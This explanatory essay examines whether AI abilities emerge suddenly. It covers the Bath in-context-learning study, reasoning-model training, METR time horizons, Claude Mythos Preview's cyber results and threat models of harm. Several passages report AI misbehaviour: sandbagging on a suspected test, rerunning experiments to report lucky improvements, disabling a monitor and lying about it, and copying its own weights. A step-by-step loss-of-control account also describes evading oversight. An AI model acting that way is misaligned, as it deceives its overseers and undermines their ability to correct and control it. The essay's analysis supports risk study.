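GPT-J and Flan-T5-large differ in size, design and training data, which makes them hard to compare. Three members of the Darmstadt and Bath team, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, later ran a better-controlled version in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They did the instruction tuning themselves, producing 90 tuned models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and from Mistral 7B, using up to 37 training tasks. They then compared the tuned models, without examples, with the original base models, which received correct examples.

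The base and tuned models generally did well on the same tasks, and the correlation was statistically significant. Both also did worse after the same changes, which included translating the prompts into Scottish Gaelic and replacing informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2".

One experiment more directly tested the proposal that models convert instructions into examples. The researchers trained a model to write its own worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The results suggested that a model can learn to turn instructions into useful examples, even for new tasks, but they don't establish that ordinary instruction-tuned models do anything similar internally.

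The correlation has the same weakness as the earlier overlap. Two versions of one network share their pretraining, so they will probably do badly on the same tasks whatever instruction tuning does. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that their tuned models solved no task that the base models couldn't solve with examples. That is closer to evidence of a limit on what tuning can add, but it covers only a small set of tasks and models of at most 13 billion parameters. On the BIG-Bench tasks, where the versions scored most alike, the base model did about as well without examples. Neither examples nor tuning made much difference on those tasks, so they can't show whether the two work in the same way.

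The researchers conclude that pretraining data limit what instruction-tuned models can do, and that existential concerns are "overstated". They contrast extending existing patterns with "truly novel inference steps", but did not measure how novel any step was. They also call extrapolation from data that include the whole web "undeniably powerful". A limit set by everything people have put online could be very loose, and many harmful plans would need only new combinations of known techniques.

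### From GPT-3 to every model that hallucinates

The most ambitious claim in the 2024 paper concerns models that the team did not test. Lu and colleagues write that their findings hold for any model that hallucinates, meaning that it produces fluent but false statements, or that needs careful prompting. They say this applies "regardless of scale or number of modalities" and give GPT-4 as an example. Their argument is roughly this:

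1. A model that follows instructions without reasoning will sometimes produce fluent nonsense.
2. GPT-4 sometimes produces fluent nonsense.
3. So GPT-4 follows instructions without reasoning.

This doesn't follow, because nonsense can have other causes. A model may reason correctly from a misremembered fact, or invent a reference because it never learned the right one. A lawyer who gets the date of a judgment wrong may still argue the case well. Sensitivity to wording is also a matter of degree, and people too answer survey questions differently when the wording changes.

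Hallucination shows at most that a model's reasoning is unreliable or doesn't cover everything it writes. Only testing a much larger model can show whether it has the same abilities as GPT-3.

Later tests gave a different result for at least one of the 22 tasks, GSM8K. In the 2024 experiment, the base GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models with 70 billion to a trillion parameters solved 91 to 99% of the problems without worked examples. Those figures overstate how reliable the models were, because a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, and some of the problems may have been in the training data. Still, the models succeeded without examples or instruction tuning, the kind of success that was missing on this task in the 2024 experiment.

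### The paper, the announcement and the policy post

The paper contains several hedges that public accounts of it mostly left out. Those accounts include the university's announcement and Tayyar Madabushi's policy post on a University of Bath blog, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*.

| | Lu and colleagues | University of Bath | Tayyar Madabushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future systems | Future AI could still pose an existential threat | Language models are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grow | A different technology might pose a threat, but nothing indicates that this is "likely or even possible" |
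| Misuse | Malicious users can write convincing fake news and phishing messages | People can still misuse the technology | Fake news and propaganda are the most pressing threat |
| Advice | Stay vigilant in AI safety research | Keep deploying language models "without safety concerns" | Make policy for existing threats, not hypothetical ones |

The policy post makes the strongest claim. No experiment on existing language models could show that a completely different technology is unlikely to be dangerous, let alone that the danger might be impossible.

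The announcement also opens with the claim that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". This is true in the limited sense that using a model doesn't normally change its weights. But the worry about emergence is about the next model, which developers will train on more data and which may well have skills the present one lacks.

Some of the exaggeration comes from the paper itself, however. Lu and colleagues write of "affirming their safety" and of dispelling concerns about hidden hazardous abilities. Their tests used short questions about shuffled balls, proverbs and social situations. None of the 22 tasks involved making a long plan, deceiving someone or breaking into a computer. None measured the effects of fake news, the danger that the researchers think deserves more attention.

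### Whether prompt-driven abilities are safer

Lu and colleagues argue that if in-context learning explains the apparent emergent abilities, models would be safer for two reasons. In-context learning is predictable, because smaller models already show some of it, and it depends on what the user puts in the prompt.

The claim about predictability conflates a general skill with its uses. In-context learning may get steadily stronger with scale without anyone knowing which tasks it will make possible next. Berti and colleagues note that it can have abrupt results even if it doesn't improve abruptly. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues themselves describe it as growing more powerful with scale until it reaches a "critical point" at which a model can solve a particular task. That sounds much like the threshold in the 2022 definition. In-context learning can also appear suddenly within a single training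 run, as the work on induction heads found and as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) predicts for small models.

A developer who tests each new model with five examples per task could still be surprised by what the latest one can do. Knowing that in-context learning was responsible would help explain the surprise afterwards, but it would not have given the developer any warning.

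Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make a stronger claim about prompts. They argue that a model "will never gain 'agency'" through in-context learning, because what it does always depends on the user's input. On this view, a model that deceives someone in a test is responding to a prompt that set up the deception, not pursuing a hidden aim of its own. If that is right, it rules out one risk, that a chatbot will spontaneously form a plan against its users.

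But a prompt can specify a goal without specifying how to reach it. If someone tells a model to increase a company's profits, the model has to choose the steps, and it may choose some that the person would never have approved. We can't learn from the 2024 experiment how often this would happen, since its tasks required answers rather than courses of action. Prompts also don't have to come from a careful user. One AI system can write prompts for another, and a model that reads web pages may treat their text as instructions.

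A reader of an early version of the paper drew the opposite conclusion in an online discussion, taking the result as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. The reader argued that if most of these abilities come from prompting, they are easier to reach than previously thought. People have tried only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so existing models may have strong abilities that no one has found yet, and using them would need little or no extra training.

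One of the authors agreed that the abilities depend on prompts, but replied that there was no evidence of models planning or reasoning beyond what their prompts explicitly required. The author was mostly discussing the danger of a model that acts on its own, while the reader's argument applies to anyone who wants to get more out of a model, including someone with bad intentions. A criminal who needs five worked examples to get useful help can write them, or copy them from someone who already has.

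## What frontier models have done since 2024

In August 2024 the University of Bath announced that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. The next month OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first *reasoning model*, which was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, the company's main general-purpose model at the time, scored 12%.

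### How developers train reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting had shown that large models do better on many problems when they write out their steps. Reasoning models learn to do this well through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program makes its successful attempts more likely. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

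DeepSeek trained one of its models, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, using problems with answers that a program could check. Nobody showed it worked solutions. The model attempted each problem several times and earned a reward for each correct answer. The training program then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

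Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

If all 16 attempts are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training therefore works only if the model occasionally succeeds.

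R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers also grew longer, without any instruction about length. The number of parameters did not change, so this was not an emergent ability under the 2022 definition, which concerns scale.

The Bath prediction can fairly be read as covering only models getting bigger, whereas these gains came from a new kind of training. That distinction doesn't justify the advice to keep deploying language models "without safety concerns", because developers were always likely to change their training methods as well as the size of their models.

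### Whether this training adds new abilities

Sceptics have a better argument in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts rose into the hundreds.

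If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% on every problem | 95% on 80 problems, zero on the other 20 |
| Problems solved with 1 attempt each, on average | 2 | 76 |
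| Problems solved with 256 attempts each, on average | 99 | 80 |

The training has made this model far more useful but left it with 20 problems it can never solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mostly make a model more likely to use reasoning its base model could already produce.

One reply is that some of the base models' correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right one through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the steps, and counted an attempt only if both the steps and the answer were right. The trained model then stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested. But Yue and colleagues had read some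 of the base models' successful attempts at hard problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems, so guessing can't explain all of the base models' successes.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argues instead that earlier experiments stopped too soon. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model often solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had failed at every attempt. This looks like a new ability, though the original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions.

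These experiments used fairly small open models, and the leading companies publish little about their much larger training runs. The answer may also vary by task. Making existing skills reliable can be enough to make a task with many steps possible, so the dispute matters less for risk than it first seems.

### From school problems to research

GSM8K, the set of school word problems on which GPT-3's base model had done no better than chance, is no longer a useful test of leading models. OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023, well before the Bath announcement. The prompt included worked examples, so Lu and colleagues would presumably attribute the score to in-context learning. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on some of the benchmark's practice questions.

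*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested how much models had memorised by giving them more than a thousand newly written problems similar to those in an existing benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading ones did about as well on both sets.

Harder tests have replaced GSM8K. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026, has a section on the USA Mathematical Olympiad but none on GSM8K. The Olympiad has six problems that require written proofs. Bennett (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 problems, equivalent to losing one point out of 42. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, scored 42.3%. Since proofs can earn partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring is unlikely to explain the gap between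 the two scores.

Writing such proofs takes complex reasoning in any ordinary sense of the words, so the 2024 prediction failed in less than two years. Even if the model only recombines patterns from its training data, doing so is enough to solve very difficult mathematics.

Results on research tasks are more mixed. When an outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those insights on a simplified version of the task. But Anthropic reports that the model also reran identical code in about 160 experiments, mostly to get a lucky measurement that it could record as an improvement.

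*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. The evaluation organisation METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the designs good enough. The best model came close, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Benchmark scores stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. The non-profit METR uses a measure with no fixed maximum, the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

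METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, and staff look for attempts that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, which has the form

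P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and *h* and β are fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If it is 0.6, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as *h*.

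The measure describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model spends on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

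### From one hour to 27

These are METR's estimates for some leading models. The first four come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the fifth from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements, so the January values are approximate.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
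| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by 20 November 2026, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

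In January, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or more. That change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By May, METR warned that the set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. An increase from one hour to 27 in about 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6, but the two endpoints come from different tests.

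The individual estimates are also uncertain. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and METR estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people.

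Doubling the length of a task may not always raise its difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. A model that improved steadily would pass through that range quickly, so its time horizon would seem to leap. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more regularly with the logarithm of time, so this effect can't explain the growth in time horizons since March 2025.

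Forecasters who knew about the trend were still surprised by individual models. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the November result of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, as far as results on different tasks can be compared, so the Opus 4.6 result was a poor guide to the rest of the year.

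The trend may also hold only for work that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious objection to using the trend to predict when AI will replace researchers. The objection is weaker for hacking, because a model can often check whether an attack worked.

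Even smooth growth can surprise a developer who tests infrequently. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. A developer who tests once a year would measure 27 hours one year and about 270 the next, and would never see a model near the threshold. Tests every three months would give roughly 27, 48, 86, 153 and 272 hours, so the developer would see models approaching the threshold before they crossed it. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and applies to the harmful project.

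### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent report of a jump in a dangerous ability concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but decided against general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to selected companies and open-source organisations so they could repair their systems first.

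Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills and that they emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

This resembles what Ganguli and colleagues warned about in 2022. But hacking is closely related to programming, since someone who can find and fix a bug already knows much of how to exploit one. Developers could have expected models that were better at programming to be better at hacking, even if they couldn't say how much better.

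The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report Anthropic's results on three other tests, two of which came from academic researchers. Here are the main scores:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
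| AISI's expert-level security challenges | 73% | No model could complete one before April 2025 |
| AISI's simulated network attack, completed | 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had completed it |
| The same attack, average steps out of 32 | 22 | 16 (Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitGym, 898 known software flaws | 157 exploited | 15 (Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws in one program | 21 at the highest level | None for other models with the same tools |
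| SCONE-bench, simulated theft | $35 million | About $20 million (next best model) |

The size of the jump depends on the measure, much as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. Mythos Preview's ability looks completely new if only a finished network attack counts, but when AISI counted steps, Mythos Preview completed 69% of them and Opus 4.6 completed 50%. Opus 4.6 had also exploited a few of the flaws in ExploitGym, so that ability already existed in a weak form. The difference between a partial attack and a complete one still matters to a company under attack.

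AISI estimates that the simulated attack would take a person 20 hours. It was easier than many real attacks because the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The earlier result was therefore not a limit on what Mythos Preview could do.

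In these tests, AISI "explicitly directed" the model to attack and gave it access to the network. That is consistent with Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' claim that what a model does always depends on its prompt. But the testers supplied an objective, and the model worked out how to reach it. A criminal could supply the same objective, so the claim does not rule out misuse, even if models never take actions that nobody requested.

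### How large the leap was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published it, tracks AI progress and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

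Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equally capable. According to Epoch AI, this was because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. The model found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

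Anthropic also measured a jump in general ability. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single score and compared the recent rate of improvement in its best models with the earlier rate. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic warns that Mythos Preview's score is very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

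Hacking ability was already rising quickly, and someone who extended the trend would have expected this level around November 2026, seven months after it was reached in April. That is a large error for anyone planning defences, but the increase was still more predictable than the 2022 definition suggests.

### Scale, training and tools

A jump in capability between two models can come from greater scale, a new training method or better tools around the model. The 2022 definition covers only jumps that come from scale, and the public evidence on Mythos Preview doesn't show how much scale contributed. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances its human researchers made without significant help from AI. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances secret, so other researchers cannot check the explanation or use it to predict the next jump.

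R1-Zero is a much cleaner case, because the base model stayed the same and only the training changed. A scaling law fitted to earlier base models could not have predicted that gain. But more reinforcement learning does not always produce a large jump. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had greatly increased both reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs, and that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

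Tools include the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run commands and returns the results to it. When METR moved to a new scaffold, its estimated horizon for the reasoning model o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes were within the range of uncertainty. Switching between two good general-purpose scaffolds evidently makes only a modest difference, but a specialised one may make a larger difference. On ExploitBench, the only other model to reach the highest level did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

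Allowing more computation can have a similar effect. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI expects a higher limit would have raised Mythos Preview's results further.

Improvements in tools need the most attention after a model's release, because a better scaffold or a bigger budget can give new abilities to a model that has already passed its tests. If the weights are public, the developer may never find out. A larger model or a new training method, by contrast, produces new weights, which the developer can test before anyone else uses them.

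## Which harms depend on advanced reasoning, and which on its sudden arrival

Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the trend among earlier models had suggested, which left companies less time to prepare. But a model that had reached the same skill when expected would be just as dangerous to a company with a weak network, and some other harms need hardly any skill from the model. To tell these cases apart, researchers use *threat models*, step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm would come about, and ask what an AI system would have to be able to do at each step.

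### Seven harms and the abilities they need

The abilities in this table come mainly from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on most of the harms that worry governments. The last two columns are inferences from those abilities. "Advanced reasoning" means working out a multi-step solution that the prompt does not supply.

| Harm | Abilities required | Is advanced reasoning necessary? | Does sudden arrival make it worse? |
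|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Long-term planning, acting without help, awareness of its situation, deception | Yes | Yes, because people may already have given the system too much access |
| Automated AI research | Writing code, designing experiments, judging results | Yes | Yes, and it could speed up the arrival of other abilities |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Finding and exploiting flaws, linking many steps, recovering from mistakes | Yes for a whole attack, no for help with parts of one | Yes, until defenders have repaired their systems |
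| Help with biological weapons | Expert knowledge, solving laboratory problems, designing molecules | Depends on what the user already knows | Yes, because controls on materials take time to set up |
| Fraud and propaganda | Fluent writing or speech at low cost | No | Slightly |
| Errors in critical uses | None, since the harm comes from unreliable abilities | No | Slightly, if people start relying on a new system too quickly |
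| Slow loss of human influence | Doing most work better or more cheaply than people | For much skilled work | Not necessary, but a faster change leaves less time to adapt |

The University of Bath's argument relies on the assumption that the feared harms need complex reasoning. This is true of loss of control, but not of every harm in the table.

Biological weapons are hard to classify because different users need different help. A beginner needs explanations and advice when an experiment fails. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures, though only trials with people can show how much such advice helps in a laboratory. An expert might get more from specialised software that designs proteins or whole genomes. Bengio and colleagues describe one such model that generated a heavily modified virus, which infects bacteria and not people. In another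 case, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic. Neither task required planning or reasoning about people, so a chatbot's failure on a reasoning test is no evidence about what such tools can do.

Cyberattacks also depend on who does the planning. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work in a break-in, and that people had stepped in only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks alone. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an undefended network.

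In critical uses such as medicine, harm comes from what a model can't do reliably, not from advanced reasoning. Better models make fewer mistakes per task, but people also use them for more tasks. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% while use grows from 1,000 cases to 10,000, the number of errors doubles from 50 to 100.

Automated AI research matters partly because it could make gradual progress more sudden. At METR's latest rate, models would reach month-long tasks in nine and a half months. If AI systems doubled the speed of progress, that would take less than five months. Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration of this kind plausible by 2030, but also think shortages of data or energy could slow progress.

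### Loss of control, step by step

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They list seven relevant capabilities:

- acting autonomously, which includes making plans and carrying them out despite obstacles;
- deception;
- working out what people believe and intend;
- situational awareness, which is the ability to use information about itself and its setting;
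- evading oversight;
- persuasion;
- making and maintaining copies of itself, and adapting them to new conditions.

Experts don't agree on how many of these capabilities a system would need, or at what level. The system would also need a *propensity*, or tendency, to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the chance.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its servers, and the agent starts pursuing a goal the company never intended. The agent would first have to plan a series of actions towards this goal over days or weeks, and change course when one of them failed. Bengio's team judged that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough, partly because they lost track of their progress. The team cited a doubling time of seven months for time horizons. METR's November figure of 3.6 months suggests that this obstacle is shrinking about twice as fast as the team's figure implied.

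The agent would also need to understand its situation, including which of its actions the company monitors. Early forms of this ability already exist. During one evaluation, o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test and considered doing badly on purpose.

The AI would then have to keep going when people tried to stop it, perhaps by running a copy of itself elsewhere. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. But in another set of tests, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computers, so they would have had trouble finding somewhere to run a copy.

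All of this would matter only if the agent had a motive, meaning that it consistently acted towards an aim its developers or users did not intend. Somebody could deliberately give it a harmful aim, and training can also produce an unintended one. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It still played competently but pursued the wrong aim. This is much weaker than evidence that an AI system would resist people to protect such an aim.

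The evidence on deception has a similar limitation. In some experiments, models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". These results are better evidence of what the models could do than of what they would do without such an instruction.

Finally, the agent would need an opportunity, which Bengio and colleagues divide into the importance of the systems it works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. An agent that manages cloud servers could start new ones, whereas a customer-service chatbot usually could not.

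The harm requires all of these conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. A model that really can't plan, for example, can't take control by planning. Evidence that a model lacks such an ability is therefore reassuring, but it applies only to the model tested, and a later model may acquire the ability. But limits on access can remain in place when the model changes, as long as people keep enforcing them.

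Suddenness matters because people grant access based on past experience. A company might give an agent wide permissions because the current model is too weak to misuse them, then switch to a new model without reviewing those permissions. If planning or deception improved sharply between the two, permissions that had been safe would become dangerous with the switch. With smaller improvements, the company would have a better chance of noticing minor incidents first.

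Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others believe AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

### Mass fraud, step by step

Fraud requires much less advanced reasoning. The model only has to produce convincing messages cheaply, because the criminal supplies the motive and the plan and has to get the messages to victims.

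Models were already fluent enough to often pass as human before the first reasoning models appeared. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, people mistook GPT-4o's text for a person's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. The same model scored 12% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

Low cost can matter more than skill. Here is an invented example, in which a fraudster sends personal messages to strangers:

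| | A person writes each message | A model writes each message |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| Share of recipients who pay | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Average amount stolen from each victim | $400 | $400 |
| Average takings per message | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Profit per message, before delivery costs | −$1.00 | $1.95 |

The model is only half as persuasive as the person, but its lower price makes a losing business profitable. A test that compared their persuasive skill would not reveal this.

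The remaining obstacle is reaching victims. If finding and contacting each person cost more than $1.95, the model's messages would lose money too. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing content often costs more than producing it, which is one reason laboratory studies may overstate the effect of AI propaganda. Email providers and phone companies may therefore be able to do more against mass fraud than a developer who tests models for reasoning.

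A sudden improvement in AI models would make only a limited difference to mass fraud. In a study of 17 models, each tenfold increase in training compute made messages about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive, a slow and steady gain. Suddenness would matter more in some cases. For example, a bank that identifies customers by voice would have to replace that check quickly once cloned voices could pass it. Better reasoning would presumably help with long, carefully targeted scams, but mass fraud was possible without it, so finding that a model has no emergent reasoning would not rule this harm out.

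### How arrival affects danger and warning

Suppose models in two worlds reach the same dangerous level of hacking skill on the same day. The skill arrives in a single release in one world and grows over three years in the other. The next morning, a criminal with access to the model could break into the same unprotected networks in either world. The only difference is that people in the second world had three years to protect their networks.

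The level of danger depends partly on whether a model has an ability, while the way the ability arrives affects how much warning people get. Evidence that abilities never jump would give people less reason to expect surprises, but it would not be a reason to think the abilities are less dangerous.

Warning also helps only if people measure the ability while it is still weak, know of a defence, are willing to pay for it and can have it ready in time. Suppose a hospital system needs two years to replace its vulnerable software, and tests show that models will be able to attack that software in nine and a half months. The replacement will be more than a year late, even if progress is smooth and the forecast is correct.

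The two kinds of harm can overlap, because an advanced ability is sometimes more dangerous when it arrives suddenly. A jump may give one developer or attacker an ability that nobody else has, including the people trying to defend against it. When an ability spreads gradually, defenders can usually get it too. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was an attempt to give defenders access first.

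### The case for correcting problems as they appear

There is a good argument that gradual progress should make people less worried. Most technologies have caused harm, and people have usually learned to limit it by seeing what went wrong in use and changing the technology or the rules. If AI improves in small steps, developers and governments can do the same.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related case against working on distant problems too early. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argues that most innovation has been small, incremental and spread across many industries. He compares early work on AI catastrophe to worrying in the year 1000 about cars, television or nuclear weapons. He thinks people would deal with even a severe problem better once they knew its details.

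Studying speculative harms takes researchers' time away from other problems, and broad restrictions on security tools could hold back the people who repair software. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Hanson's comparison was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because researchers can now test models that already show weak forms of the relevant abilities, whereas nobody in the year 1000 could have examined an early car. His point about cost still counts against expensive measures designed for one detailed scenario, but less against measures that also prevent ordinary harms. For example, limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from mistakes and from criminals who hijack the agent, even if nobody ever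 loses control of an AI system.

Learning from mistakes also works better for some harms than for others. Fraud consists of many separate crimes, and victims can recover from most of them, so banks can learn from one and prevent the next. But the first engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. So even if an ability grows smoothly, the harm may not begin with small incidents that people can learn from.

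Some gradual changes may also become impossible to undo, even if no single step looks irreversible. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined people handing more and more work to AI until they depended on the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he argued, they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

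### Accounts of catastrophe without a jump

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) set out a fuller version of this worry two years earlier. It describes two ways society could lose control of its future without one AI system suddenly taking over.

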